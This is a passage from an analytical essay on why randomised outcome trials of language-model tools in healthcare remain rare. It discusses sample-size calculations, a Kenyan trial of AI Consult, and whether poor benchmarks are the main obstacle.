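Studies like these are still a small part of the research. Ferreira and Rosa (2026), in *Large language models in healthcare*, reviewed 78 studies published up to April 2026. Two thirds used only benchmarks or old records, nine took place in real clinical care, and six were controlled trials. Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, reviewed 247 studies and found that they most often measured accuracy.

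Mental health research has a similar gap. Only four of the 55 papers reviewed in *It’s Not Only Attention We Need* assessed effects on treatment or its outcomes. *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities, Revisited* cites another review, in which 83% of 60 ChatGPT studies had no human participants.

One reason is the number of patients required. If an event happens to a share p₁ of patients without a tool and p₂ with it, the number needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level is about:

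n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

A trial would need about 73,000 patients per group to detect a fall in deaths from 2.0% to 1.8%, and even more if it randomised clinicians instead of patients, as the Kenyan trial did. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so each extra patient adds less information. With about 90 patients per clinician, Agweyu and colleagues allowed for this by increasing their sample by half (a "design effect" of 1.5). The table applies the same assumptions to other effects.

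| Fall in event rate | Patients per group | Patients per group with design effect | Clinicians in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 3,500 | 80 |
| 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 16,200 | 360 |
| 2.0% to 1.8% | 73,000 | 110,000 | 2,400 |

The Kenyan trial was designed to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. Few tools halve the rate of bad outcomes, so a smaller but worthwhile benefit could easily have gone undetected. Recruiting more patients from the same officers would not have solved the problem. Under the trial's assumptions, even an unlimited number of patients from one officer would provide only as much information as about 180 unrelated patients. With 103 officers, that is equivalent to about 9,200 unrelated patients per group, far short of the 73,000 needed. The researchers considered extending the trial to study rare serious events but decided against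 it after simulations suggested they would need more than 100,000 patients.

Models also change faster than trials can finish. At the Kenyan trial's pace, recruiting 220,000 patients would take more than five years. That trial enrolled its patients in 12 weeks, but its results appeared almost a year after recruitment ended. It tested GPT-4o, whose HealthBench score was less than half of GPT-5's. A negative result or a safety finding for an old model may not apply to its successor, which makes long trials less attractive to potential funders.

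Companies may not need such a trial to sell a tool. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit, so the researchers did not need the kind of permission that trials of new devices often require. A developer in that position has little reason to spend years proving an effect on deaths, especially if customers will buy the tool because it saves time or produces better notes.

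Benefits are also harder to find where care is already good. For this reason, Korom and Kiptinness argued in *Primary care in Kenya* in 2022, when Penda was using an older system based on fixed rules, that Kenyan clinics were a better place to test decision support than well-resourced hospitals full of specialists. But Penda's care had improved by the time of the trial, and Agweyu and colleagues suggest that this left less room for AI Consult to help.

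Finally, researchers have to choose an outcome. The choice is obvious for a blood pressure drug, but AI Consult checks everything from coughs to pregnancy care. An outcome broad enough for all these patients will include many events the tool could not have prevented, and an outcome specific to one disease will miss most of what the tool does.

### Whether poor benchmarks are the main cause

Fleming and colleagues claim that poor benchmarks are the main reason for the lack of outcome research. It was broadly true in 2023 that benchmarks were poor and outcome studies rare. But for the claim to hold, researchers or hospitals must also have held back from outcome studies because they had no better benchmark, and this must have mattered more than other obstacles, such as cost, sample size and the newness of the models.

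The evidence for the last two premises is weak. Several teams had no good public benchmark, so they made a small test of their own and went ahead. Penda launched AI Consult more than a year before OpenAI released HealthBench, and relied on its audit and on trying the tool with clinicians. Penda chose GPT-4o partly because it responded quickly. The San Diego team had compared its system with expert reviewers on sepsis cases, and Duke's physicians wrote their own tasks for the trial of Scout.

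Benchmarks alone also don't easily explain the difference between research on burnout and research on patients' health. Both depend on the same medical benchmarks, but within about three years of Fleming's paper, several randomised trials had measured burnout or exhaustion, while very few trials of language models had measured patients' health. Sample size is a better explanation. The Wisconsin scribe trial could study burnout with 66 clinicians because more than half of them had high exhaustion at the start, whereas a trial that measures deaths may need more than 100,000 patients. The comparison is imperfect because most of the burnout trials tested scribes and most of the patient trials tested advice on diagnosis and treatment.

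HealthBench is a better benchmark, but OpenAI reported that adoption in health care remained slow even as scores on it rose. Korom and colleagues, some of whom work at OpenAI, argue that the main bottleneck is now putting models into practice. OpenAI sells models, so it has an interest in saying that they are already good enough. It may also be too early to judge the effect of better benchmarks, because a large trial planned after HealthBench appeared in 2025 might still be running.

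The weaker claim that benchmarks influence which tools reach a trial has better support. Developers train models to score well on them, and Stanford used early MedHELM results when choosing models for ChatEHR. Agweyu and colleagues justify their trial partly by citing studies in which models matched or beat clinicians on written cases. If the wrong model scores best on those tests, researchers may spend years on a trial of a tool that had little chance of helping. A small hospital without the staff to write its own test may not start a trial.

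However, the Kenyan example also counts against the original claim, because results on written cases helped make the argument for a trial. High scores on an unrealistic benchmark can encourage outcome research as well as discourage it. Even a more realistic public benchmark would be much cheaper to use than a trial is to run, so it might lead to better benchmark studies without producing many more trials.

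The history of scribes gives some support to Fleming and colleagues' argument. Scribes had a public benchmark by 2023, and researchers have since tested them in more trials than most other uses of language models. But scribes were also finished products that hospitals wanted to buy, and their effects on time and burnout are fairly easy to measure. Any of these factors could explain the number of trials.

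Poor benchmarks were therefore probably a contributing cause but not the main one. For patients' health, the size and cost of the trials are a more convincing explanation. For burnout in 2023, the simplest explanation is that capable models were new. The most direct way to test this judgement would be to interview hospitals that considered an outcome study and decided against it. If most of them said they had no trustworthy way to choose a model, Fleming and colleagues' claim would be much stronger.
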